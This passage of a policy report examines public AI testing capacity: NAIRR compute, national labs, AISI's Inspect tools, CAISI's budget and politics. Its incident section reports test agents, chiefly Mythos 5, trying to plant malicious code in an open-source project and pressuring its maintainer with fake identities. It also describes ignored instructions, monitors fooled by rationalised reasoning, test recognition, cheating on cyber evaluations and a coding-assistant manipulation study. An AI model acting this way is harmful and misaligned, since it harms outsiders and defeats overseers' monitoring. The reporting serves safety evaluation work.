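These add up to 1,360 GPUs, a quarter of the number in Isambard-AI. NAIRR also offers about 870 older A100s and several kinds of experimental AI chip. It shares many of these machines with other research programmes, so its own users can get less than these totals.

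This is still plenty for testing open-weight models, since one copy of GLM-5.2 needs about a dozen of the newer GPUs. But ACCESS, the NSF programme that allocates time on many of the same machines, has funding only until 2027, according to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026).

### What the companies give

Thirteen federal agencies besides NSF contribute to NAIRR, as do 28 companies, non-profits and foundations. NIST gives only advice on testing and risk management. The table shows some of the companies' pledges, as NSF describes them.

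| Company | Pledge |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of cloud computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million in cloud credits, with access to leading models |
| Voltage Park | 1 million GPU-hours |
| Amazon | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |

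Some of these contributions are large enough to be useful for testing. Voltage Park, a GPU rental company, donated hours on H100s. One copy of GLM-5.2 fits on two servers with eight H100s each, so running ten copies for three weeks would take about 80,000 GPU-hours. The donation would be enough for a dozen such tests. OpenAI's $1 million would pay for about 66 runs of the larger hacking test priced earlier, if OpenAI's models cost about as much as Opus 4.6.

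A researcher's independence from a donor depends mostly on whether the donor gives hardware or access to a model. Someone who runs an open-weight model on Voltage Park's GPUs is in much the same position as CAISI on its rented servers, while a researcher who uses OpenAI's credits to test OpenAI's models depends on the company for both the model and the money. NSF also doesn't mention any versions of the models that refuse fewer requests.

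Companies also help allocate the resources. At least two reviewers assess each proposal, and a committee with a representative from every provider then matches the successful ones to computers or credits. Applicants who want only government-funded resources can ask to keep their proposals hidden from non-government partners. This is sensible protection for anyone who plans to criticise a company, but it doesn't help those who need that company's closed model.

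No company appears to have used the committee to veto a project it didn't want, though outsiders would have trouble telling a veto from an ordinary shortage of credits. Companies have more influence over NAIRR's "deep partnerships", in which they work directly with selected researchers on terms that vary by partner.

Donations can also run out. By September 2025, the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google were "on pause". Michael and Middelkoop give no reason, but NAIRR had warned from the start that it might remove resources once projects had claimed everything on offer. NAIRR's dependence on donations may grow, because a draft bill described in Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) would explicitly let it accept cash, services and property from companies.

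### Safety and evaluation projects

NAIRR has supported some work relevant to testing. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette built MalInstructCoder to see whether an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into adding malicious code to output that looked normal. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that they found such attacks were possible, but gives no success rate. A testing body could use this kind of work to decide what to look for in coding models.

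A team at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated 3D environment in which a model looks at images of a rope and tries to tie, untie or change a knot. The models did well at simple untying but got worse as the knots became more complex. This is a proper evaluation, but it measures spatial reasoning and is little help in judging whether a model is dangerous.

The National Deep Inference Fabric at Northeastern University may matter more in the long run. It uses NAIRR resources, including DeltaAI, to let researchers examine the internal computations of large language models, which government testers rarely do. The project mainly provides equipment for other people's research, so its value for oversight depends on what those researchers find.

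These are a few projects out of hundreds, and NSF's other examples include identifying farm pests and planning cancer treatment. Safety has also become less prominent in the programme's priorities. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* reproduces the 2024 call for proposals, which had a separate focus area for AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. By September 2025, the nearest equivalent was half of an item that also covered scientific discovery, and it mentioned "interpretability, security and trust".

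### Could CAISI use it?

Federal agencies can apply under the 2024 call, so CAISI is formally eligible, although individual machines may have stricter rules. CAISI does not appear to have applied. Everyone on a project must work through an eligible US-based organisation, which seems to exclude AISI and the EU AI Office.

The normal application is a three-page proposal. Reviewers meet about once a month, and the applicant hears back within three months. Getting set up on the machine takes another one to three weeks. CAISI finished its test of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, so it could not have waited for this process. A newer start-up route takes at most two weeks for approval but provides only limited computing on one resource for up to three months.

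CAISI would find it hard to avoid the delay by applying for a year's allocation before it knew which models it would test. NAIRR tells researchers to apply when they are ready to start, and its reviewers expect a detailed calculation of the computing needed, which a testing body can't easily provide for a model that doesn't exist yet.

Another problem is that NAIRR publishes each project's title, abstract, lead researcher and resources, and requires the team to share its results. This openness would have suited the GLM-5.2 assessment, which CAISI published anyway, but not a test whose existence the government wants to keep secret. CAISI might also have to negotiate over private tasks such as PortBench. NAIRR has a secure branch for research on sensitive data such as medical records, but NSF does not describe it as a place for classified tests.

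### The national laboratories

The Department of Energy's national laboratories are better suited to secret work. They have some of the country's largest computers and many staff with security clearances, including at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for nuclear weapons.

Livermore helped build Stormbreaker, a system for testing language models and agents in simulated power-grid settings, which the Department of Energy announced in *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026). An ordinary benchmark gives different models the same fixed tasks. Stormbreaker lets testers keep the model the same and change its instructions, tools or surroundings one at a time, which helps show why it succeeded. Testers can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. The department offers the system to electricity companies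 and other laboratories, but it announced no results for particular models.

The laboratories have also tried out models with the companies that develop them. In an "AI Jam Session", more than 1,000 scientists at nine laboratories gave frontier models problems from their own fields and assessed the answers. OpenAI, which helped to organise the session, says the feedback was meant to inform future systems. Specialists can find errors that a general benchmark would miss, but the session was closer to product testing than to an independent check.

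OpenAI has also put models on supercomputers at the nuclear weapons laboratories for scientific and technical research. So a developer will sometimes let a closed model run on government machines, which could solve several of the problems with testing on the developer's servers. But this isn't evidence that laboratory staff are allowed to inspect the weights or publish what they learn about the model's dangers.

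CAISI can draw on expertise elsewhere in government without running a laboratory itself. NIST says evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group of national security specialists. NIST does not say how much testing the energy laboratories do, and some of that work is probably classified.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more formal role for federally funded research centres. Centres working for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the standards behind the government's classified hacking tests. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from AI developers because their contracts restrict outside work.

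The energy laboratories have similar strengths but closer ties to the industry. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* reports that Congress gave the Energy Department $150 million through 2026 for its laboratories to build AI models with companies. A laboratory might still test a partner's model honestly, but it would have a stake in the partnership's success.

### Does research computing strengthen oversight?

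Supporters of public compute can argue that it helps oversight indirectly, by training people, producing open test methods and letting outsiders check results. Checking results has the clearest connection to computing. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no cloud budget. Four H100s have 320 GB of memory, less than half of what GLM-5.2 needs. Most academics therefore couldn't repeat CAISI's test without outside help, which NAIRR could provide. No NAIRR project appears to have repeated a government test yet.

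Open methods do reach governments, as the Carnegie Mellon cyber test and the student hacking puzzles did. But neither example shows that NAIRR's computers were decisive, and many useful tests depend more on ingenuity than on computing power.

The evidence on training is weaker still. NAIRR had reached 6,000 students by early 2026, but NSF does not appear to have published how many of them learned to evaluate models or went on to work in government. The operations centre's deputy director, quoted by Bruch, describes the benefits mainly as start-ups, products and discoveries. Students who learn to run large models on NAIRR machines may well go to work for AI companies rather than government.

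Award counts don't show whether researchers used their access or what they achieved with it. In *After the Award*, Lavinda (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to AI, including NAIRR, and found that seven reported no measure of use or results. Eighteen days after she asked, her own university had not decided whether her team could use 25 donated accounts. NAIRR requires progress reports, so NSF should know more than most about what the pilot's users achieve. It could publish how many projects tested models, what they found and whether any government body used the results.

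Even if NAIRR were much larger, a government testing body would still have work that academics can't do for it. Researchers choose their own topics and publish when they are ready, while a government may need an answer within days of a model's release. If an outside team reported a dangerous ability, CAISI would need its own staff and computing to check the claim.

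## Inspect: test software written by a government and shared by many

A testing body needs test software as well as computing power. AISI released its test software, Inspect, in April 2024 for anyone to use and change, and CAISI used it to run its agent tests of GLM-5.2.

### One test, step by step

CAISI built one of its hacking tests, CTF-Archive, from 285 difficult puzzles on a cybersecurity platform at Arizona State University. In Inspect, each puzzle is a task containing instructions for the model, the puzzle's files and the correct answer, called a flag, which the model does not see. The tester can give the task to any model, closed or open-weight, without changing the rest of the test.

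CAISI used Inspect's standard scaffold, ReAct (short for reasoning and acting). It works much like the loop in the student hacking puzzles, and stops when the model submits an answer or reaches its token limit.

The agent's commands run in a sandbox, separate from the machine that runs the model. So when AISI tests a closed model, the developer controls the model, but AISI controls the sandbox and decides whether it can reach the internet.

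Inspect scores these puzzles by checking the flag. GLM-5.2's 39.3% works out at 112 of the 285. Other tests need more judgement to score. In FrontierScience, another AI model decides whether each short answer is correct, so the score also depends on how well that model grades.

Inspect saves a transcript of every message, command and result. All failures count the same in the score, but the transcript can show whether the model took a wrong approach, refused the task, ran out of tokens or had a broken sandbox. Only a wrong approach is good evidence that the model lacks the ability.

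### Tools built around Inspect

AISI has since released several more tools, including the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit of August 2025, which helps testers build secure sandboxes for large numbers of agents. Such sandboxes are hard to build because they have to limit what an agent can learn as well as what it can do. In an experiment described in April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform and took steps to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research.

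Two other tools help testers analyse transcripts. A single attempt at a hacking task can use 50 million tokens, and a test can include hundreds of attempts, so nobody can read everything. Inspect Scout analyses transcripts in bulk. Transect, which AISI released in October 2026, helps a tester follow an agent's work, pick out what deserves a closer look, and check their interpretation against the transcript. This check matters because a tester can easily form a plausible theory of why an agent failed that does not match what it did.

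The Engineering Playbook of June 2026 made parts of the wider system that AISI runs its tests on public. A new institute may find this more useful than another set of puzzles, since getting large tests to run reliably takes a lot of engineering. AISI has also released optstop, a tool for ending tests early.

### What a testing body gains from its own software

Developers run tests with their own software, often called a harness. A government that used a developer's harness would have to accept the developer's choices about which tools the model gets, when an attempt ends and how to count a crash or a refusal. It would also have trouble testing a rival developer's model in the same way. With Inspect, CAISI could give Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 the same puzzles, tools and limits. It could also add private tasks such as PortBench and keep the transcripts.

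A testing body also works faster when it has its own software. AISI spent thousands of hours building its first sets of tests. By November 2024, it reported that it could run several testing exercises at once on models from different developers.

However, this control covers only the sandbox and the records. A closed model's developer still receives the test questions and decides whether the tester can see the model's full reasoning. A developer's scaffold may also suit its own model better, in which case tests with a standard scaffold will underestimate what the model can do. A tester with enough time could use the standard scaffold to compare models and the developer's to look for the highest score.

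### When several testers share a fault

Even without a fault, the set-up can change a score noticeably. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, the test of fixing bugs in real software, tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the scaffold, the token budget and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a task). It does not say how large the gap is or how much each difference contributes. Anyone who compares CAISI's score for one model with another evaluator's score for a second model could therefore mistake a difference in set-up for a difference in ability.

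Suppose Inspect's standard scaffold had a fault that ended some attempts too early. AISI and CAISI would both get scores that were too low, and because their results agreed, each might take the other's as confirmation. The ranking of the models could also be wrong. In AISI's work on token budgets, newer models gained more from long attempts than older ones did, so they would probably lose more if attempts were cut short. The two governments would then underestimate the most capable models in particular.

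A fault can also make scores too high. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations. If a shared test leaves a shortcut open, every institute that uses it may credit models with abilities they lack.

Moving a test into Inspect can also introduce mistakes. When CAISI rewrote ExploitBench to run in Inspect, it adjusted the standard scaffold to closely match the public version of the test. That was sensible, but it also shows that two benchmarks with the same name may not be exactly the same test.

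More institutes may come to share these methods. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul of an international network of ten testing bodies, whose members include the UK, the US, the EU, Japan and Kenya. Members showed one another their tools, including AISI's Engineering Playbook, and the network completed its first guidance on best practice.

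The main reply to this worry is that Inspect's code is public, so an institute that finds a fault can correct its own copy without waiting for AISI. It could not read a developer's private harness, let alone correct it. Shared tools also make results easier to compare. AISI and CAISI formed different impressions of GPT-5.5's hacking ability, and the difference would have been even harder to explain if they had also used unrelated software.

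I find this reply mostly convincing. A common tool has large benefits, and a government that wrote everything itself would make its own mistakes. But public code only helps if somebody checks it, and the puzzle in Inspect Evals that specified the wrong form of a password went uncorrected until May 2026. A cheap precaution would be to rerun a sample of tasks with an unrelated scaffold and investigate any large difference. CAISI did something similar when it reproduced Z.ai's published scores for GLM-5.2, though only on short questions, not agent tasks.

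### NIST's tests with withheld data

NIST, CAISI's parent agency, is also trying tests that use secret data. In July 2026 another part of the agency, the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores them all on the same data with the same metrics (NIST, 2026). It withholds the data so that nobody can train a model on it.

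This deals with a weakness of public benchmarks, since a model cannot have memorised answers that its developer never had. A fault could still affect every participant, because they all depend on NIST's data and scoring, and outsiders cannot easily check questions they aren't allowed to see.

The programme is also far from testing for dangerous abilities. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In the first of its four phases, the programme will accept very few additional tests and models. A testing body can get much of the same benefit for dangerous abilities by running private tasks on public software, as CAISI does with PortBench.

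### The incident of July 2026

A badly designed test can also affect people who have nothing to do with it, as happened when AISI's test agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI's security staff discovered this on 28 July 2026, and its *Incident Report* followed a week later.

AISI had been using seven models to compare an existing simulated network with a new one. The table shows how many runs went wrong.

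| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being watchful.

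Mythos 5 misbehaved in about a fifth of its runs, but that figure is hard to generalise from. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs were not independent, and the usual ways of calculating a margin of error assume independent runs.

The agents did not break out of their sandbox. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In the runs that AISI had set up wrongly, the agent concluded that it could not succeed without going beyond the task's limits. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

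AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the activity had started on 25 July and went on for up to three days before anyone noticed. General security monitoring caught it, because AISI had no system for watching the test itself as it ran. AISI accepts that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable.

Private organisations have had similar accidents. Anthropic found four incidents in hacking tests of its own models, all in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. According to Hexnode, a software company, OpenAI disclosed another case, in which a configuration error gave an OpenAI model internet access during a hacking exercise run by Irregular. The fictional target had the same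 name as a real website, and the model attacked the real site.

The four Anthropic incidents illustrate the danger of shared test infrastructure, since one partner's mistake affected several tests. They also suggest that a government would not avoid such accidents by leaving the tests to companies.

### What AISI changed

AISI told GitHub what the agents had done, and worked with the company to remove what they had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. AISI also paused its riskiest hacking tests. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, had helped with the work.

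AISI had promised three changes before restarting the riskiest tests, and reports that it has now made them:

- It controls much more tightly what agents can reach on the internet. Staff now have to justify giving an agent internet access at all.
- It monitors tests while they run, and the monitoring can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It has reconsidered how it designs tests and their surroundings. It had promised, among other things, extra checks that each task is correctly set up and that the agent can solve it in the intended way.

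AISI describes these changes as a first phase. An agent with restricted access may do worse in the tests than it would for a real attacker, who can use the whole internet. AISI's hacking scores from before and after the summer may also not be fully comparable, which would make it harder for AISI to estimate how fast models are improving.

### Why instructions are not enough

AISI's follow-up study of 23 October gives some reason to doubt that telling the agents to leave real people alone would have been enough. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. They took the agent's summary of its work from just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let Mythos 5 carry on.

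Even with all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples (12%). Such an instruction would normally be in the prompt, so this doesn't show how often the model would ignore one there. But even a much lower failure rate would be too high if the target might be a real person.

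Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception, though the researchers suspect this was partly because it recognised that it might be in a test. They left GPT-6 Astra out of this part because it recognised the simulation too often. As models get better at recognising simulations, simulated tests will become weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere.

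The study also suggests that AISI's new monitoring could miss attacks. Mythos 5 often justified its attacks by reasoning, on poor grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation, and a monitor that reads this reasoning may accept it. Järviniemi and colleagues note that, for this reason, Anthropic's own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed the model's behaviour in an earlier incident. Blocking network traffic works whatever the model's reasoning, so it seems more dependable than monitoring. AISI (2026) likewise concludes that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

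The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, gives similar advice. It warns organisations not to rely only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It also recommends giving agents few permissions, issuing login details that expire quickly, and rehearsing an emergency shutdown. It is mainly for senior leaders, which seems right because someone with authority has to decide how much risk a test may pose to outsiders.

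### Who is responsible for a test

A government that runs its own tests becomes responsible for what the agents do. Anthropic and OpenAI supplied the models in July, but AISI wrote the instructions, opened the internet connection and ran the tests with the developers' classifiers switched off. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The maintainer who rejected the malicious code had not agreed to take part in a government test.

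This responsibility adds to what in-house testing requires. Besides researchers and computing power, a testing body needs security staff who can watch a test and stop it at any hour, and people who can find and warn anyone the test affects. It has to be able to do without its riskiest tests for a while, as AISI did for about two months. In a self-hosted test, the developer cannot see what is happening, so the testing body also has to do any monitoring the developer might have done.

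The incident also left AISI investigating its own mistakes, and it was open about them. A few researchers at Anthropic got the full transcripts, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared on the same day as AISI's follow-up. But Anthropic had a stake in the findings too, since its model carried out most of the attacks. AISI therefore also asked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, for an independent review, and was still giving it access to the transcripts in late October.

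## CAISI: what a testing centre costs and who directs it

AISI could stop its riskiest tests for two months and rebuild its set-up because it had the staff and money. CAISI has far less of both. In 2026 it also lost two directors, and administration officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports on AI models.

### The budget

CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal 2026, the US budget year that ended in September. Congress appropriated up to $10 million. The other $5 million or so came from a two-year loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. ABC News's figure of $10 million includes only the appropriation.

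For fiscal 2027 the president requested $27 million for CAISI, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, tests of Chinese models and assessments of AI progress. The White House prepared the request before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out. In November, more than a month into the new fiscal year, ABC News still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year. If that is right and nothing has replaced the loan, CAISI now has a third less than it had in fiscal 2026.

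The House bill of June 2026 would authorise $20 million a year until 2032, less than the president asked for. Congress would still have to provide the money separately. The bill's sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Roll Call reported that he also proposed and withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on technical experts. The committee approved the bill unanimously, but it does not appear to have become law.

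### What $84 million would pay for

IFP has published the most detailed estimate of what CAISI needs. It listed the tasks the administration gave the centre in 2025 and estimated how many staff each would need. A "limited" centre that runs basic tests and sets baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. An "equipped" centre that carries out every task would cost up to $84 million.

In the larger version, IFP puts $24.6 million towards developing tests and standards and $13.7 million towards running tests and tracking AI progress. Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries gets $10.2 million, and bringing AI experts into government gets $3.5 million. These amounts total $52 million, and the other $32 million pays for leadership, support staff, overhead, contractors and compute.

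The estimate is mostly a count of people. IFP starts from $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $350,000 per employee. It then adds 10% to the pay bill for overhead. Contractors and grants cost 10% of that new total, and compute costs 8% of it. If P is the pay bill:

total budget = P × 1.10 × (1 + 0.10 + 0.08) = 1.298 × P

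In a budget of $84 million, pay is $64.7 million, enough for about 185 people. Pay and overhead together come to $71.2 million. Compute is 8% of that, or $5.7 million.

The table applies the same proportions to the other budgets. It converts the compute money into GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour for one H200, or $24 an hour for a server with eight.

| Budget | Amount per year | People it could pay for | Compute | GPU-hours |
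|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in fiscal 2026 | $15 million | 33 | $1.0 million | 340,000 |
| House bill | $20 million | 44 | $1.4 million | 450,000 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | 57 | $1.8 million | 590,000 |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | 59 | $1.8 million | 610,000 |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | 185 | $5.7 million | 1.9 million |

The staff numbers show what each budget could support, not how many people CAISI employs. The equipped centre would get 2.8 million GPU-hours at a rental price of $2 an hour, and 1.4 million at $4.

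At $3 per GPU-hour, the equipped centre could run about 217 GPUs all year, 4% of the size of Isambard-AI. That is plenty to test open-weight models. Running ten copies of GLM-5.2 for three weeks, each on its own server, takes about 40,000 GPU-hours and costs $121,000. The equipped centre could afford 47 such tests a year, and even the 2026 budget would cover eight.

Compute may become a tighter limit as tasks get longer. A test as long as MirrorCode costs about $300,000 per model. If they spent their compute money on nothing else, the equipped centre could run such a test 19 times a year, and a centre with $15 million could run it three times. IFP's 8% for compute seems reasonable for the tests of early 2026 but could soon be too low.

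IFP may also have underestimated how many staff are needed. It expects new tests to last many years before they need major updates, so that the people who build them can move on to other work. But models went from solving none of AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them in about a year, so a testing body probably needs a permanent team writing harder tasks.

The cost of staff is also uncertain. IFP notes that its flat rate understates the cost of senior researchers, whom CAISI would have to pay more than the ordinary federal maximum to compete with industry, and overstates the cost of administrators. CAISI's costs could be lower because agencies with their own weapons experts could share the work of building chemical and biological tests, and the NSA has since taken on the classified cyber tests.

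### The comparison with AISI

AISI's budget of £66 million a year is roughly $80–90 million, about the same as IFP's equipped centre would have. AISI employs more than 100 technical staff, plus teams for policy, operations and strategy. It should also be able to do more with its money, because the UK government has already paid for Isambard-AI, while CAISI has to obtain its own GPUs.

IFP also calculates that the US would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK as a share of total government spending, but this is a poor guide to what CAISI needs. Testing GPT-5.5 costs about the same in Washington as in London, and a government doesn't need to run ten times as many tests because it spends more on defence and pensions.

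A better reason for the US to spend more is that CAISI has more to do. Most leading developers are American, and CAISI works on security standards and assesses foreign AI as well as running tests. Even so, $84 million looks like a sensible target, mainly because a working institute of about that size already exists.

IFP suggests that Commerce could give CAISI extra money by moving funds from elsewhere in NIST, which has about $1.1 billion for its laboratories and considerable freedom in how it spends most of it. Another suggestion is a non-profit foundation that could accept money from industry and charities to support CAISI's fellowships and partnerships. This could bring in scarce experts quickly, but if AI developers contributed, CAISI would partly depend on the companies it tests.

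### When a government should do the testing itself

A government could save money by leaving more of the testing to private firms. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments and private firms divide the work in nine other kinds of audit, including aircraft certification, medical software approval, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, and audits of companies' annual reports.

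They found that public bodies do more of the work themselves under these conditions:

- An accident could seriously harm people outside the industry.
- Experts understand the risks poorly.
- Checking a company's claims is expensive or intrusive.
- The auditor has to see sensitive information.

Public bodies also tend to be more involved when a few companies dominate the market. Aviation meets these conditions, and government staff help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence on the security of radio devices, and the government only supervises the auditors.

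Where less is at stake, Stein and colleagues would give the work to whoever can do it most efficiently because they already have the staff, skills and access. For AI, they recommend that governments run the most safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that need some access to a model's internals. They think private firms, supervised by the government, could run most tests that use only questions and answers, and could audit a company's management and security.

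CAISI doesn't quite follow this division. Its assessment of GLM-5.2 used only prompts and outputs, so a private firm could have done most of it, and Irregular published similar tests. The case for a public tester is stronger when a test requires secret knowledge about weapons or a version of a closed model that refuses fewer requests. But a government also learns how to test by running ordinary tests, and Stein and colleagues advise AI institutes to build expertise that way.

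They estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. They call the estimate rough and simplistic, partly because the size of an industry doesn't necessarily show how many audits it needs. IFP's figures imply about 185 people, which is broadly compatible with that estimate, but both numbers are too imprecise to confirm each other.

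The study's more basic limit is that it describes who audits in other industries but not whether the audits work. Governments may have chosen some of these arrangements for political reasons or kept them out of habit. The four conditions are still useful for deciding which tests to do first, and frontier AI seems to meet all of them.

Stein and colleagues count public bodies among the most independent auditors, which is fair if "independent" means independent of the company being tested. A public body can still depend on the politicians who appoint its director, set its budget and decide what it may publish. All three became issues for CAISI in 2026.

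### The executive order and the NSA

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, with NIST only advising. The NSA handles electronic spying and code-breaking, and CISA helps defend civilian networks.

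The director of the NSA uses the classified tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting several officials. The order doesn't list NIST among them. In a letter to the White House, Republican senator Budd (2026) reads the order as also letting the NSA director decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Thirty days is about 20 working days, which is long enough for most tests according to the EU's code of practice. But the arrangement is voluntary, and the order explicitly rules out using it as the basis for a licence.

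CAISI keeps the unclassified work, including cyber tests, biological and chemical risks, and assessments of foreign models. But the order moves the most important decision about a model's hacking ability to an intelligence agency.

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finalised the framework for working with developers, but it did not release the document, the measures it would use or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). CBS News (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

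According to a press report, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the framework exempts cheaper open models. The government can still download and test these models once they are public, so it loses little evidence. It does lose early access, which was valuable for Kimi K3.

### Who runs the centre

In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had worked at the Energy Department and at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the government. Fall resigned in July after three months.

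It is unclear whether Fall left by choice. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, cited public reports that the White House had forced out both directors. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood from the start that Fall's appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director. Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

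Critics mostly worry that the government will go easy on the AI industry. The removal of Burns suggests the government could also treat one company worse than the others. Either would damage trust in CAISI's results. If CAISI published a poor score for an Anthropic model, readers would have some reason to wonder whether politics had influenced it.

The centre's new name is probably less significant. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order required the whole executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became CAISSI. The 2025 renaming, by contrast, came with a shift in emphasis towards national security and foreign AI. The House bill would change the name again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

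### Did CAISI stop publishing?

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* describes this as part of a fight within the White House over who reviews the most powerful models and how much the public sees. In November the Associated Press reported (via ABC News) that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

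Yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI on 23 July. It has also continued to publish guidance. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which advises organisations on what to do when an AI agent goes beyond its instructions during training or testing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) followed on 24 November, with a call for comments on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help.

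The two accounts are consistent if "research" in the Associated Press story means assessments of particular models. NIST listed no new assessment between the Kimi K3 report and early December. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested and wrote about, and Moonshot released the weights of a successor to Kimi K3.

The two July assessments, both of Chinese models, appeared after the reported pause had begun. The pause may have applied only to American models, whose developers give CAISI confidential access, or officials may have made exceptions for reports that showed Chinese models behind American ones. Khanna's letter refers to the blocked reports and also quotes the Kimi K3 assessment, so he evidently saw no contradiction between blocking some reports and publishing that one.

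The public assessments stopped at about the time the White House finalised the framework in August, which is when a pause meant to last until the order was in effect should have ended. Officials above CAISI may have ordered the pause, but CAISI had also just lost its director, and other staff had left. It may have had fewer people to test models and write the reports.

A government can also publish a report but leave out some of the findings. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to test Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, and to publish the results where appropriate. Khanna, citing the South China Morning Post, wrote that CAISI had dropped these findings from its latest reports. Such an omission would be harder for outsiders to notice than a complete halt, because the rest of the report still looks normal.

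The Associated Press also reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two anonymous former officials, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. If it is true, the White House could easily influence CAISI without issuing a formal instruction that Congress or a court could examine.

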